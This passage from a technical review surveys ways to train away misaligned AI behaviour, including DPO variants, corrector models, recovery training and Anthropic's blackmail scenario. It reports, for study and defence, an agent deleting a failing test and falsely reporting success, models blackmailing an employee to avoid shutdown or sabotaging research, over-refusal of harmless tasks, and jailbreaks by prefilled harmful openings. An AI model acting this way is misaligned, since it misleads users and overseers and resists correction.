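$$L_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \hat r^+ - \hat r^- - \beta\lambda \max\!\left(0,\ \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}\right) \right)$$

According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues used values of $\lambda$ between 5 and 500. In the worked example, a $\lambda$ of 5 gives a loss of 0.403, still below the starting loss of 0.693. A $\lambda$ of 50 gives a loss of 8.3, so training would strongly discourage this outcome. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the penalty doesn't fully solve the problem, because the rejected answers still dominate training and can push probability towards answers unlike any in the data.

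D'Oosterlinck and colleagues went further and set the direction for each answer separately. They proposed two versions of anchored preference optimisation (APO):

$$L_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r^+) + \sigma(\hat r^-), \qquad L_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(\hat r^+) - \sigma(\hat r^+ - \hat r^-)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the corrected answer and lowers that of the misaligned one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the misaligned one further. The table compares the losses for the worked example, using $\lambda = 50$ for DPO-Positive. The second and third columns give log-probabilities.

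| Outcome | Corrected | Misaligned | DPO | DPO-Positive | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −40 | −41 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected rises, misaligned falls | −30 | −48 | 0.168 | 0.168 | −0.399 | −0.114 |
| Both rise | −20 | −38 | 0.168 | 0.168 | −0.306 | 0.035 |
| Both fall | −42 | −60 | 0.168 | 8.300 | −0.320 | −0.395 |

DPO gives the same loss for all three changes. APO-zero's loss is lowest when the corrected answer becomes more likely and the misaligned one less likely. The loss is still below zero when both become less likely, so APO-zero discourages displacement but does not rule it out.

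APO-zero makes sense when the corrected answer is better than what the target model normally writes. If a weaker model wrote the corrected answer, raising its probability could make the target worse, so APO-down is more suitable. Training on the minimal revisions produced large gains with APO-zero, but even the best APO-down checkpoint lost 1.05 points. APO-down did best with the judged answers from other, mostly weaker models. It could also suit pairs in which the reviser left the fault in, because neither answer should become more likely.

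Researchers are still proposing other changes to DPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the push against the misaligned answer depending on the current probabilities of the two answers. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term to conserve their total probability, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the drift measure used to derive DPO's loss.

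### B-DPO and its missing test

Two other proposals from 2026 deal specifically with safety training. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, suspected that models overfit to whichever half of a pair they understand better. They measured understanding by mutual information $I$, which here means how much the prompt reduces the model's average uncertainty about the next token. Their method, B-DPO, gives the better-understood half less weight:

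$$\tilde L = -\log \sigma(\lambda^+ \hat r^+ - \lambda^- \hat r^-), \qquad \lambda^+ = \frac{2 (I^-)^\alpha}{(I^+)^\alpha + (I^-)^\alpha}, \qquad \lambda^- = \frac{2 (I^+)^\alpha}{(I^+)^\alpha + (I^-)^\alpha}$$

With the paper's setting of $\alpha = 1.5$, a corrected answer with twice the mutual information of the misaligned one gets a weight of 0.52, and the misaligned one gets 1.48. Another factor keeps the overall strength of each step the same as in DPO.

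All three models responded safely to harmful requests from StrongReject more often after B-DPO than after DPO. The rate was 92.0% versus 84.0% for Qwen2-7B, 73.5% versus 70.3% for Mistral-7B, and 85.6% versus 78.9% for Vicuna-7B. Scores on general tests hardly changed. However, Zhao and colleagues did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests. XSTest contains both harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, but they ran only the harmful half, on which a model that refused everything would score perfectly.

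B-DPO might also make displacement worse. On harmful prompts, mutual information tended to be higher for the safe answer, so B-DPO usually weakens the push towards that answer and strengthens the push against the unsafe one. Zhao and colleagues tracked the margin between the two answers, which can grow even as the safe answer becomes less likely.

### Suan's trade-off between safety and over-refusal

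Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, did measure over-refusal. Their loss has two parts. With $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ for the log-probabilities of the two answers, and $d^+$ and $d^-$ for how far each has moved since training began, it is

$$L_{\text{Suan}} = -\log \sigma(\ell^+ - \ell^- + \tau) + \beta\,\big[\log \cosh(d^+/2) + \log \cosh(d^-/2)\big]$$

The first part pushes the answers' probabilities apart but fades once the corrected answer is more likely. The second penalises any change in either answer's probability. With their settings of $\tau = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, training on the date-program pair would stop after each log-probability had moved by about 0.9, if the two could move independently. DPO has no such stopping point, because a larger margin always lowers its loss.

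The table shows averages over eight open models trained on the same safety pairs with several methods. IPO is an older variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin.

| Training | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% |
| IPO | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% |
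| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% |

Training with Suan avoided most of DPO's over-refusal but led to more than twice as many harmful answers. This is probably a better balance for a general assistant, though not for a system in which a single harmful answer could do serious damage. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan's settings and used published defaults for the other methods, so the comparison favours Suan. In Gemma-2, the probability of the preferred answers fell sharply under DPO but not under Suan.

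DPO made these models refuse too much, whereas it made Razin and colleagues' models refuse too little. The difference may come from the training pairs. Cherednichenko and Klypa paired safe answers with unsafe ones, so training clearly favoured safe answers and made the models too cautious. Most of the pairs in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment contained two refusals, so they didn't clearly favour refusing over answering.

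Suan may work less well when the correction is much longer than the fault. The first part of its loss compares raw probabilities, and before training, a detailed honest report is usually far less likely than "All tests pass." This part would then push the model toward the correction at close to full strength, and the penalty, which never pulls harder than $\beta/2$, would do little to restrain it.

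### How pairs can be close and still safe

The previous section recommended close pairs, while Razin and colleagues recommend pairs with clearly distinct answers. These are largely compatible because they concern different kinds of closeness. In most pairs in the refusal experiment, both answers refused and differed only in wording. The halves of a good minimal pair share most of their wording but differ in behaviour, as when the agent deletes the test in one and doesn't in the other.

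A developer should first make sure that only one answer in each pair contains the fault. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) keep a pair only if the two answers' risk scores differ enough and the preferred answer is itself safe. The first condition would remove most pairs in which both answers are refusals, and the two together would remove pairs in which the reviser left the fault in.

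Some conflict remains even for good minimal pairs. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ have the same length, the CHES score is zero for identical answers and negative for all others. Two answers that differ by a few words will score close to this maximum, so a filter that removes high-scoring pairs could discard the pairs that the developer worked hardest to make. Razin and colleagues did not test the score on datasets made up of such edits, so it is unclear how well it would work on them.

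The results with APO-zero suggest that it is better to keep these pairs and change the loss. Stopping early may also help, since D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that DPO behaved like APO-zero early in training, with relatively high implicit rewards, and like APO-down later. This fits the success of Castricato and colleagues, who used plain DPO on revision pairs with a high $\beta$ and got nearly all of their improvement in the first pass.

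During training, developers should track both the margin and the corrected answers' log-probability on pairs held back from training. If the log-probability falls, they have reason to sample new answers, but the fall alone doesn't prove that training has failed. It is harmless if the agent still reports the failing date test in different words.

### When to train on the corrected version alone

SFT on the corrected version never trains the model against the misaligned one, so it avoids this cause of displacement. It is safer when the two halves differ in consistent ways unrelated to the fault. When GPT-4-turbo wrote every preferred answer from scratch, SFT beat all four preference losses that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tried.

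SFT is also safer when one answer is only slightly better than the other. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, in which a model has rated every answer. They used DPO for pairs with a clear difference in rating, then SFT for the 7,387 pairs with the smallest differences. On AlpacaEval, after adjusting for length, the model's answers beat GPT-4-Turbo's 14.4% of the time, compared with 9.4% when they used DPO throughout. But on another test, Arena-Hard, the mixed method scored 16.6% and DPO alone scored 20.4%.

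Using SFT for too many pairs removed the benefit. When Pang and colleagues used it for about half of the data, the AlpacaEval figure fell to 3.8%, almost the same as before preference training. A small rating gap also isn't the same as similar wording, since two very different answers can be equally good and changing one word can turn an honest report into a lie. These results therefore don't suggest moving a minimal pair to SFT when one half has an obvious fault.

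SFT is also enough when the target model would almost never write the misaligned version, because making that version even less likely gains little and could still interfere with learning the corrected one.

SFT still needs a corrected version that is good enough to copy, since Geng and colleagues found that imitating the better of two weak answers made a stronger model worse. SFT may also leave too much of the fault in place. Arif and colleagues trained a short prefix, a set of vectors added before every prompt, to make an existing model safer. SFT alone kept the text fluent but improved safety only a little, while DPO alone improved safety but made the text worse. SFT followed by DPO produced fluent, safe answers. For the coding agent, a cautious approach would be to start with SFT on the honest reports and add preference training, with a loss such as APO-zero, only if the agent still deletes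 tests.

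## Training a model to rewrite the misaligned version

Developers can also train a model to take the misaligned version as input and rewrite it. They have trained separate models to correct finished answers or to correct an agent's reasoning before it acts. They have also trained target models to recover partway through their own bad answers.

### Aligner

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small models to correct the answers of larger ones. Each training record contains a question $x$, an original answer $y_o$ and a corrected answer $y_c$. They collected about 27,000 questions and had open models such as Alpaca-7B and Llama-2-Chat answer them. GPT-4, Llama-2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers according to written principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, leaving answers that already met the principles unchanged.

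The training is ordinary SFT with the draft added to the prompt. With $\mu_\phi$ for the corrector, the loss on one triple is

$$L = -\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)$$

The users of the combined system see only the corrector's output. If $\pi$ is the upstream model (the one that writes the drafts), the probability that they see $y_c$ is a sum over every draft $y_k$ it might write:

$$\pi'(y_c \mid x) = \sum_k \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_k, x)\, \pi(y_k \mid x) \;\geq\; \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\, \pi(y_o \mid x)$$

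Suppose the upstream model writes the false report on the date program 20% of the time, and the corrector rewrites it as the honest report half the time. Users then see the honest report at least 10% of the time, and more often if other drafts also lead to it. Training the corrector raises this minimum without changing $\pi$. The method therefore works on models that a developer can only reach through an API, and the resources needed for training do not grow with the size of the upstream model. Ji and colleagues estimate that DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model takes 11 times the resources of training a 7-billion-parameter Aligner.

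A correction usually keeps much of the original draft, so the corrector has to do a lot of copying. Ji and colleagues therefore first trained the model to return answers unchanged, then trained it on real corrections. This warm-up improved the results, although the best amount was hard to determine. They also found a direction in the trained corrector's internal activations that controls how heavily it edits. Adding or subtracting this direction changed the amount of editing almost linearly, so developers might be able to use it to restrain a corrector that changes too much.

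Across 11 upstream models and two sets of safety questions, the 7B corrector improved helpfulness by 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8% on average. The 68.9% gain in helpfulness given in the paper's abstract comes from tests of empathy and dialogue reasoning. The models with the least safety training gained most. Harmlessness rose by 47% and 71% on the two sets for Alpaca-7B, but by only 2% and 4% for Llama-2-70B-Chat, whose answers to one set also became 7% less helpful.

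The corrector improved GPT-4's harmlessness by 26.9%, compared with 15.3% when GPT-4 critiqued and revised its own answers. Self-revision improved helpfulness more, by 26.6% compared with the corrector's 17.5%. A small trained corrector can evidently remove harm that a much larger model misses in its own answers, but it can't match the larger model's general ability.

The drafts and corrections can also serve as preference pairs for training the upstream model. Direct Principle Feedback is similar, but here the upstream model wrote the drafts itself. Ji and colleagues trained Alpaca2-7B this way for three rounds, and both safety and helpfulness improved. Three rounds of training on the original preference data improved helpfulness but left the answers unsafe.

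Aligner can't start until the draft is finished, and later designs mostly try to reduce this delay. Stream Aligner corrects one sentence at a time, and the upstream model continues from the corrected sentence. The Residual Alignment Model treats the upstream model's output as proposals and trains a small module to reweight them, which allows correction token by token. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) describes a simpler saving, in which the corrector is prompted to return an empty string when the answer contains no harm, so it doesn't have to copy out acceptable answers, which are most of what a deployed model writes.

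### Correcting an agent's reasoning before it acts

A corrector that reads only the final report runs too late to stop the agent from deleting the 29 February test. But many agents write a short thought before each action, such as "Only the 29 February test still fails, so I'll delete it." A corrector can replace this with "Deleting the test would hide the bug, so I'll leave it and report the failure." The agent then chooses its next command based on the new thought.

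Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, built a corrector of this kind for computer-use agents, which read screenshots and control the mouse and keyboard. Collecting dangerous reasoning on real machines is laborious because someone has to restore the machine each time an agent damages it, so they had agents act in a text-only simulation. A language model predicted the effect of each action, while software kept a structured record of files and windows so that a file stayed in place until an action deleted it.

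A judge model then labelled every thought as safe or unsafe, agreeing with human experts on 99.3% of a sample of 500. A model rewrote the unsafe thoughts, usually so that the agent would check something first, such as where a link leads. Zhang, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the corrector, a 7B model that can also read screenshots, on 24,383 records. In 39% of them the thought was safe and left unchanged, which was meant to keep the corrector from learning to refuse everything.

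The table compares it with other defences. The unsafe rate is for one agent, ByteDance's UI-TARS, on RiOSWorld, a test of risky computer tasks. The refusal rate is an average over six agents, each given the same 39 harmless tasks.

| Defence | Unsafe rate | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | Not reported |
| GuardAgent, which writes code to check each action and stops the task if it finds a violation | 53.9% | 22.2% |
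| Thought-Aligner, an earlier thought corrector trained on text-based tools | 50.6% | 62.4% |
| An untrained 72B model told to correct thoughts | 48.4% | 8.1% |
| MirrorGuard | 13.0% | 5.1% |

The structured record seems to have mattered a lot. When Zhang, Dai and colleagues trained the corrector on transcripts that a model had made up, one agent was unsafe in 83% of tests across three kinds of risk, compared with 16% for the full method. With the full method, the agent was still unsafe in 41% of tests that involved submitting code to GitHub, where the risk was leaking private data.

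Its effect on useful work is less certain. The agent refused two of the 39 tasks (5.1%). The researchers counted refusals instead of completed tasks because current agents rarely completed the tasks even without a defence. If a rewritten thought misdirected the agent without making it refuse, the refusal rate would not reflect this.

Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, did measure completed tasks, and they separated two things that safety tests often mix up: whether a task looks risky and whether the agent is allowed to do it. They built families of four tasks that share the same tools and workflow:

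| | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks routine** | Ordinary work | Covert harm |
| **Looks risky** | Authorised work that resembles misuse | Open harm |

For the date program, the authorised but risky-looking task might be to delete a test that the user has confirmed is obsolete. The covertly harmful task might be to "tidy up" the test folder in a project whose rules forbid removing tests. An agent that only reacts to the word "delete" would wrongly object to the first task and miss the harm in the second.

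Without a corrector, most agents were too cautious. GPT-5.5 avoided the forbidden action in 99.5% of covert tasks but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. A version of Qwen3.8-27B without its safety training completed 90.2% of those authorised tasks, so they were feasible, but it avoided the forbidden action in only 66.4% of covert tasks.

Yang, Mi and colleagues trained a 14B corrector to keep thoughts that were already safe and useful, redirect those that led towards a forbidden action, and replace mistaken refusals with thoughts that continued the task. Each training example changed the original thought only as much as was needed to fix the decision. The corrector raised the completion rate on authorised but risky-looking tasks in all ten combinations of model and agent software, by an average of 18.2 percentage points. The safety rate on covert tasks rose by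 an average of 5.4 points, and stayed level or improved in eight of the ten combinations.

They also tested what training adds, by putting an untrained model in the same role. Each cell in this table gives the share of authorised, risky-looking tasks completed, then the share of covert tasks in which the agent avoided the forbidden action:

| Added to the agent | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3.5-397B |
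|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.7% / 99.5% | 36.6% / 91.2% | 23.7% / 87.2% |
| GuardAgent | 18.2% / 99.9% | 36.4% / 98.9% | 26.0% / 94.6% |
| Thought-Aligner | 32.6% / 99.7% | 51.6% / 95.2% | 45.3% / 90.7% |
| Untrained corrector | 46.7% / 87.6% | 56.4% / 89.7% | 38.9% / 88.6% |
| Trained corrector | 57.8% / 99.5% | 58.9% / 95.9% | 55.6% / 97.0% |

For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, most of the increase in completed work occurred even when the other model rewrote the thoughts without being trained to do so. With GPT-5.5, the untrained corrector also let through many more covert harms, and training removed that increase. But with the trained corrector, GPT-5.5's safety rate over all four kinds of task still fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. Its rate on covert tasks did not change, so the extra unsafe actions must have come from the other three kinds.

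Both methods depend on the thought revealing what the agent is about to do. If the agent writes "cleaning up the test folder" and then deletes the failing test, the corrector may find nothing to change. Developers also need access to the thought, but Zhang, Dai and colleagues note that commercial agent products usually hide it.

### Safety training that reaches only the first tokens

A target model can also learn to correct itself mid-answer. One reason to teach this is that ordinary safety training seems to mainly affect the start of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with the pretrained models they came from, token by token, on harmful answers. The two differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that.

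The first few words of an answer have a large effect on whether the rest is harmful. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a set of harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat answered none of these requests harmfully by default, but the rate rose to 42% when it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

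Writing a harmful answer $h$ as a first token $h_1$ followed by the rest shows how this can happen:

$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x)\; \pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make a whole harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. The probability of the rest, given that token, may stay close to 1, and then anyone who can get the model past the first token gets the rest. Standard training data does little to prevent this, because people don't naturally write examples in which an assistant starts to help with a crime and then refuses.

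Qi and colleagues made such examples by joining the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer to a refusal, so the refusal often began in the middle of a sentence. In half the examples $k$ was zero, and in the rest it ranged from 1 to 100. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 triples of request, harmful answer and refusal, along with ordinary instructions and the model's earlier answers to them.

Supplying five harmful tokens then worked 2.8% of the time instead of 42%, and supplying 40 worked 4.5% of the time instead of 57%. The model also resisted other attacks better. On one test set, the success rate of an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt fell from 66% to 19%. General helpfulness dropped slightly, with the model's win rate against an older model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Further fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the safety training.

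### Why the loss must skip the bad opening

A recovery example contains text that the model should never write. If a developer applied ordinary SFT to the whole answer, the loss would be

$$L = -\sum_{t \le k} \log \pi_\theta(h_t \mid x, h_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(r_t \mid x, h_{\le k}, r_{<t})$$

where $r$ is the refusal or other correction. The second sum teaches the model to recover, but the first teaches it to begin badly. Developers therefore mask the first sum, which means leaving it out of the loss. The model still reads the bad opening, as it reads the prompt, but gets no training to produce it.

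Suppose an agent starts a false report 1% of the time and never corrects itself, so 1% of its reports are false. Masked training that taught it to correct itself nine times out of ten would cut that rate to 0.1%. If unmasked training taught the same recovery but raised the rate of false openings to 50%, then 5% of reports would be false, five times the rate before training.

With DPO, a developer can get much the same protection by giving the chosen and rejected answers the same bad opening, since the shared tokens cancel out of the loss.

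### Course-correction and backtracking

In *Course-Correction*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) built a large dataset of this kind. They took 50,000 harmful requests with harmful answers and cut each answer at four points, spaced roughly a fifth of its length apart. After each cut they added a phrase such as "However, I cannot provide" and had Llama-2-7B-Chat continue from there. They varied the phrase so that the target model would not learn to depend on one wording. In a sample of 200 continuations, human annotators judged 98% to be successful corrections.

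Together with a fully safe answer and the original harmful one, this gave six answers to each request. Xu, Cai and colleagues ranked the safe answer first, then the corrected answers from earliest correction to latest, and the uncorrected harmful answer last. The six answers form 15 pairs per request, or 750,000 in all, and the ranking determines which answer in each pair is preferred, so no judge is needed. When neither answer in a pair is the fully safe one, both start with the same harmful text, which cancels out when the two are compared.

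After DPO on these pairs, the researchers gave each model the start of a harmful answer and counted how often it changed course within 32 tokens. The rate rose from 62% to 83% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 85% to 87% for Qwen2-7B. Training helped more against some deliberate attacks than others. The success rate of the string-search attack fell from 71% to 39% on Llama, while that of AutoDAN, which evolves hand-written jailbreak prompts, fell only from 54% to 52%.

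A model trained this way can start to comply with a harmful request before refusing it. In one example, a user asks how to write a death threat, and the model agrees, starts to give advice, and then apologises and says it can't help. The user still sees the opening, so the apology doesn't help if the dangerous detail is already there.

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) solved this with a special reset token. When the model writes this token, software shows the user only the text that follows. The earlier text stays in the model's context, which may help it write a safer second attempt. The researchers trained the model with masked SFT and then DPO. In some of the DPO pairs, the chosen answer resets after an unsafe opening and the rejected one carries on. In others, the rejected answer resets after a safe opening and becomes unsafe, so training discourages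 needless resets.

SFT alone did little, because the 8B Llama model then used the reset token on only 0.2% of harmful prompts. After DPO, it used the token on 49.9% and gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without resets. When the researchers supplied a compliant opening, 2.6% of attempts succeeded instead of 85%. An attack they designed to suppress the reset token succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 73% on the ordinary model.

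*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes a model that can go back to any point in its answer and replace only the faulty part, so it doesn't have to restart a long answer because of one offensive sentence. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) simplified this method in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*. Their model outputs the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete, then continues from there.

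They made the training data by inserting violations into good answers that the target model itself had written, so the right place to resume was already known. The earlier method, which had other models write the examples, had damaged ordinary answers, and a model trained on them won only 28% of comparisons with the untrained version. With inserted violations, the figure was 49%. Reinforcement learning followed, with a critic model that set the reward for each answer:

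| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without deleting anything | +1.0 |
| Deletes a real violation and continues well | +1.0 |
| Deletes a real violation and continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes text that was fine | −0.5 |
| Leaves a violation in place | −1.0 |

On one set of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks fell from 24–28% to 1–2% across the models tested, and scores on general knowledge and maths stayed the same. But the model gets the same reward for committing a violation and fixing it as for committing none, so its only reason to avoid violations is that a repair might fail.

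### Running cost and over-correction

An Aligner adds a second model to every request, and unless it can return an empty string, it has to write a whole new answer. Correctors of reasoning write much less at a time but run before every action, so an agent that takes fifty steps needs fifty extra calls. Models that correct themselves need no second model. Zhang, Chi and colleagues found that resets delayed the first useful token by about a second and cut throughput by 12% on harmful prompts. Making resets slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety, and on ordinary requests the model almost never reset.

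How much a corrector over-corrects depends heavily on its training data. Thought-Aligner refused 62% of harmless computer tasks. Zhang, Dai and colleagues suggest this happened because its training data had not included graphical interfaces and it treated unfamiliar input as dangerous. Examples of acceptable text left unchanged help to prevent this, as do the corrected refusals that Yang, Mi and colleagues used. Many recovery datasets contain neither. Qi and colleagues' examples all turn into refusals, and neither they nor Xu, Cai and colleagues report a test of harmless requests that look dangerous.

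Resets can also be more common than the faults they are meant to fix. The Llama model reset on half of the harmful prompts, even though the version without resets answered only 5% of them unsafely. Either some resets interrupted answers that would have been safe, or the training made unsafe openings more common. Zhang, Chi and colleagues acknowledge that some resets were unnecessary, but they did not measure how often the model's first attempts were unsafe.

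### Whether the underlying model changes

A separate corrector leaves the upstream model unchanged, so the original behaviour returns if someone runs the model without the corrector or an attacker disables the corrector. MirrorGuard was fairly robust to input text saying that the action was safe and needed no correction. Its unsafe rate rose from 6.7% to 10%, while the untrained 72B corrector's rose from 33% to 63%.

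Recovery training changes the target model's parameters, but it may mainly change how the model responds to its own mistakes. Sel and colleagues tested this by preventing a trained model from backtracking. Attacks then succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 1% when it could backtrack and 24% before any of this training. Roughly three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from repairing bad text and a quarter from writing less of it. The evidence on the reset token suggests the opposite, that training mainly reduced how much unsafe text the model wrote in the first place. When Zhang, Chi and colleagues made resets much less likely, the unsafe rate doubled to about 3%, which was still below the 5.2% of the model trained without resets.

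Models seem to have some ability to recognise harm before any recovery training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that inserting the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer brings out a clear internal signal that the text is harmful. This signal gets stronger as the answer gets longer, but is weak in the answer's ordinary tokens. A model may therefore continue a harmful answer despite having internal information that it is harmful, and recovery training may partly teach the model to act on that information.

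Developers can also extend safety training past the first tokens of a response without teaching the model to visibly correct itself. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that preference training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as ordinary DPO. The suppression persisted between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded. This makes the model less likely to continue a bad answer, so the text doesn't have to be deleted afterwards.

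Deleting text doesn't undo an action, so the difference between changing misaligned behaviour and covering it up matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. If the agent has already removed the 29 February test, a reset token erases the command from its output but doesn't restore the test. A recovery example would need to show the agent restoring the file, rerunning the test suite and telling the user what happened, with the loss masked on the deletion. The developer should also keep the discarded text, both to measure how often the agent still tries to cheat and to use as on-policy misaligned versions in further preference training.

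## What the corrected version should say, and how far the lesson carries over

A corrected version can show the right action with or without the reasons for it. In the date-program example, the agent could leave the 29 February test alone and report that 11 of 12 tests pass. It could also explain that it considered deleting the test but decided against it, because deleting it would leave the user relying on a program that rejects a valid date. The agent's action is the same in both versions, but experiments at Anthropic suggest that training on answers that include the reasons changes a model's behaviour more, even in situations unlike the training examples.

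### The blackmail test

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put models in made-up situations where doing something unethical would help them reach a goal. In its first demonstration, the model was an email agent at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. In the blackmail scenario, the agent learns that an employee named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle called off the shutdown.

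Kutasov and colleagues used this scenario and two similar ones, in which the agent can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before any extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

The researchers mostly blame a gap in Claude's safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar setting, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AIs. As evidence, they note that Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

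### Correct actions and good reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude generate scenarios much like the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which a judge model confirmed that the agent had behaved properly, and used them for SFT. The misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the company's reward model worked even worse. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) similarly reports that removing harmful actions from agent transcripts did not meaningfully reduce misalignment after fine-tuning.

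Next, they changed how Claude wrote the answers by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that a model reads before the user's message. In the most effective version, they told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, argue openly against unjust rules and leave the final decision to humans. They removed these instructions before training. Training on the new transcripts cut misalignment to about 3%, and a larger set cut it to about 1%. Limiting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the improvement did not come from extra data.

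In a sample answer written without the instructions, an agent that assesses damage to fishing vessels has the chance to sabotage a rival system. The agent spends most of the answer on the rival's safety record and its own goals, then declines in a sentence or two. In one written with the instructions, an agent has the chance to falsify performance data. It explains that this would be deceptive and against the rules, then decides to document the unfair comparison and raise it through proper channels.

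Both agents decline, but the second also finds a better course of action, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of good reasons from the effect of good conduct. The reasons were also part of the visible answer, because Kutasov and colleagues had turned off the model's private thinking.

### The "difficult advice" data

All of these scenarios resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues then built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, without tools or any stake in the outcome.

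In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to raise the share of the network that automated defences can affect without human approval from 10% to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to name a figure, because the decision belongs to people who know the grid. It suggests ways to speed up approvals and recommends giving automation more freedom only for actions that are easy to reverse.

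The pipeline has six steps:

1. Divide Anthropic's constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude improve the prompt, for example by removing a greeting in which the user gives their name, which real users rarely do.
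5. Have Claude answer with instructions in the system prompt that encourage it to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the whole exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios:

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
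|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct actions (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct actions and ethical reasoning (29 million) | about 3% |
| The same, with more data (85 million) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice (3 million) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | 19% |

Without the final rewrite, the advice was almost useless for this purpose. This is surprising, because instructions like those in step 5 had been enough to bring the rate down to 3% with the test-like scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps a model needs clearer principles when the training examples look nothing like the test.

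### Draft and rewrite as separate datasets

In the step-6 comparison, Kutasov and colleagues trained one model only on drafts and another only on their rewrites. They did not train any model on the two together, and all their SFT runs used single transcripts. The result therefore measures the value of a better corrected version, but it doesn't test contrastive pairs, so it leaves open whether the draft would have added anything as a rejected answer.

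SFT on good answers removed nearly all of the measured misbehaviour, so preference training would have had little left to improve on this test. This weakens the case for using pairs by default. The drafts would also have been weak examples of misaligned behaviour, since most of them probably gave acceptable advice that the rewrite explained better. DPO on these pairs might have taught the model to write longer answers or to mention principles more often.

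The researchers came closest to a contrast within single records, where very well-behaved answers followed a system prompt telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Including this prompt during training reduced misalignment further. The model had to learn to behave well despite the prompt.

A developer who already has the drafts could run a direct test with little extra work. The test would compare three models: one trained on the rewrites with SFT, one trained on the pairs with DPO, and one trained with SFT followed by DPO. The scenarios would need to be hard enough that SFT alone still leaves some misbehaviour.

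### Smaller experiments with stated reasons

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the idea on behaviours that are easier to measure. They trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems whose final answers appeared in a box. The trained model boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas, only 10% of the time. When each training answer began with "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the rate rose to 94.5%. It was just as high when they left the boxed answers themselves out of the loss.

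However, starting each answer with an irrelevant sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", also raised the rate, to 62.5%. Other filler sentences raised it to between 21.5% and 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Studies of training on reasons should therefore include a comparison where the answers contain filler of similar length instead of reasons.

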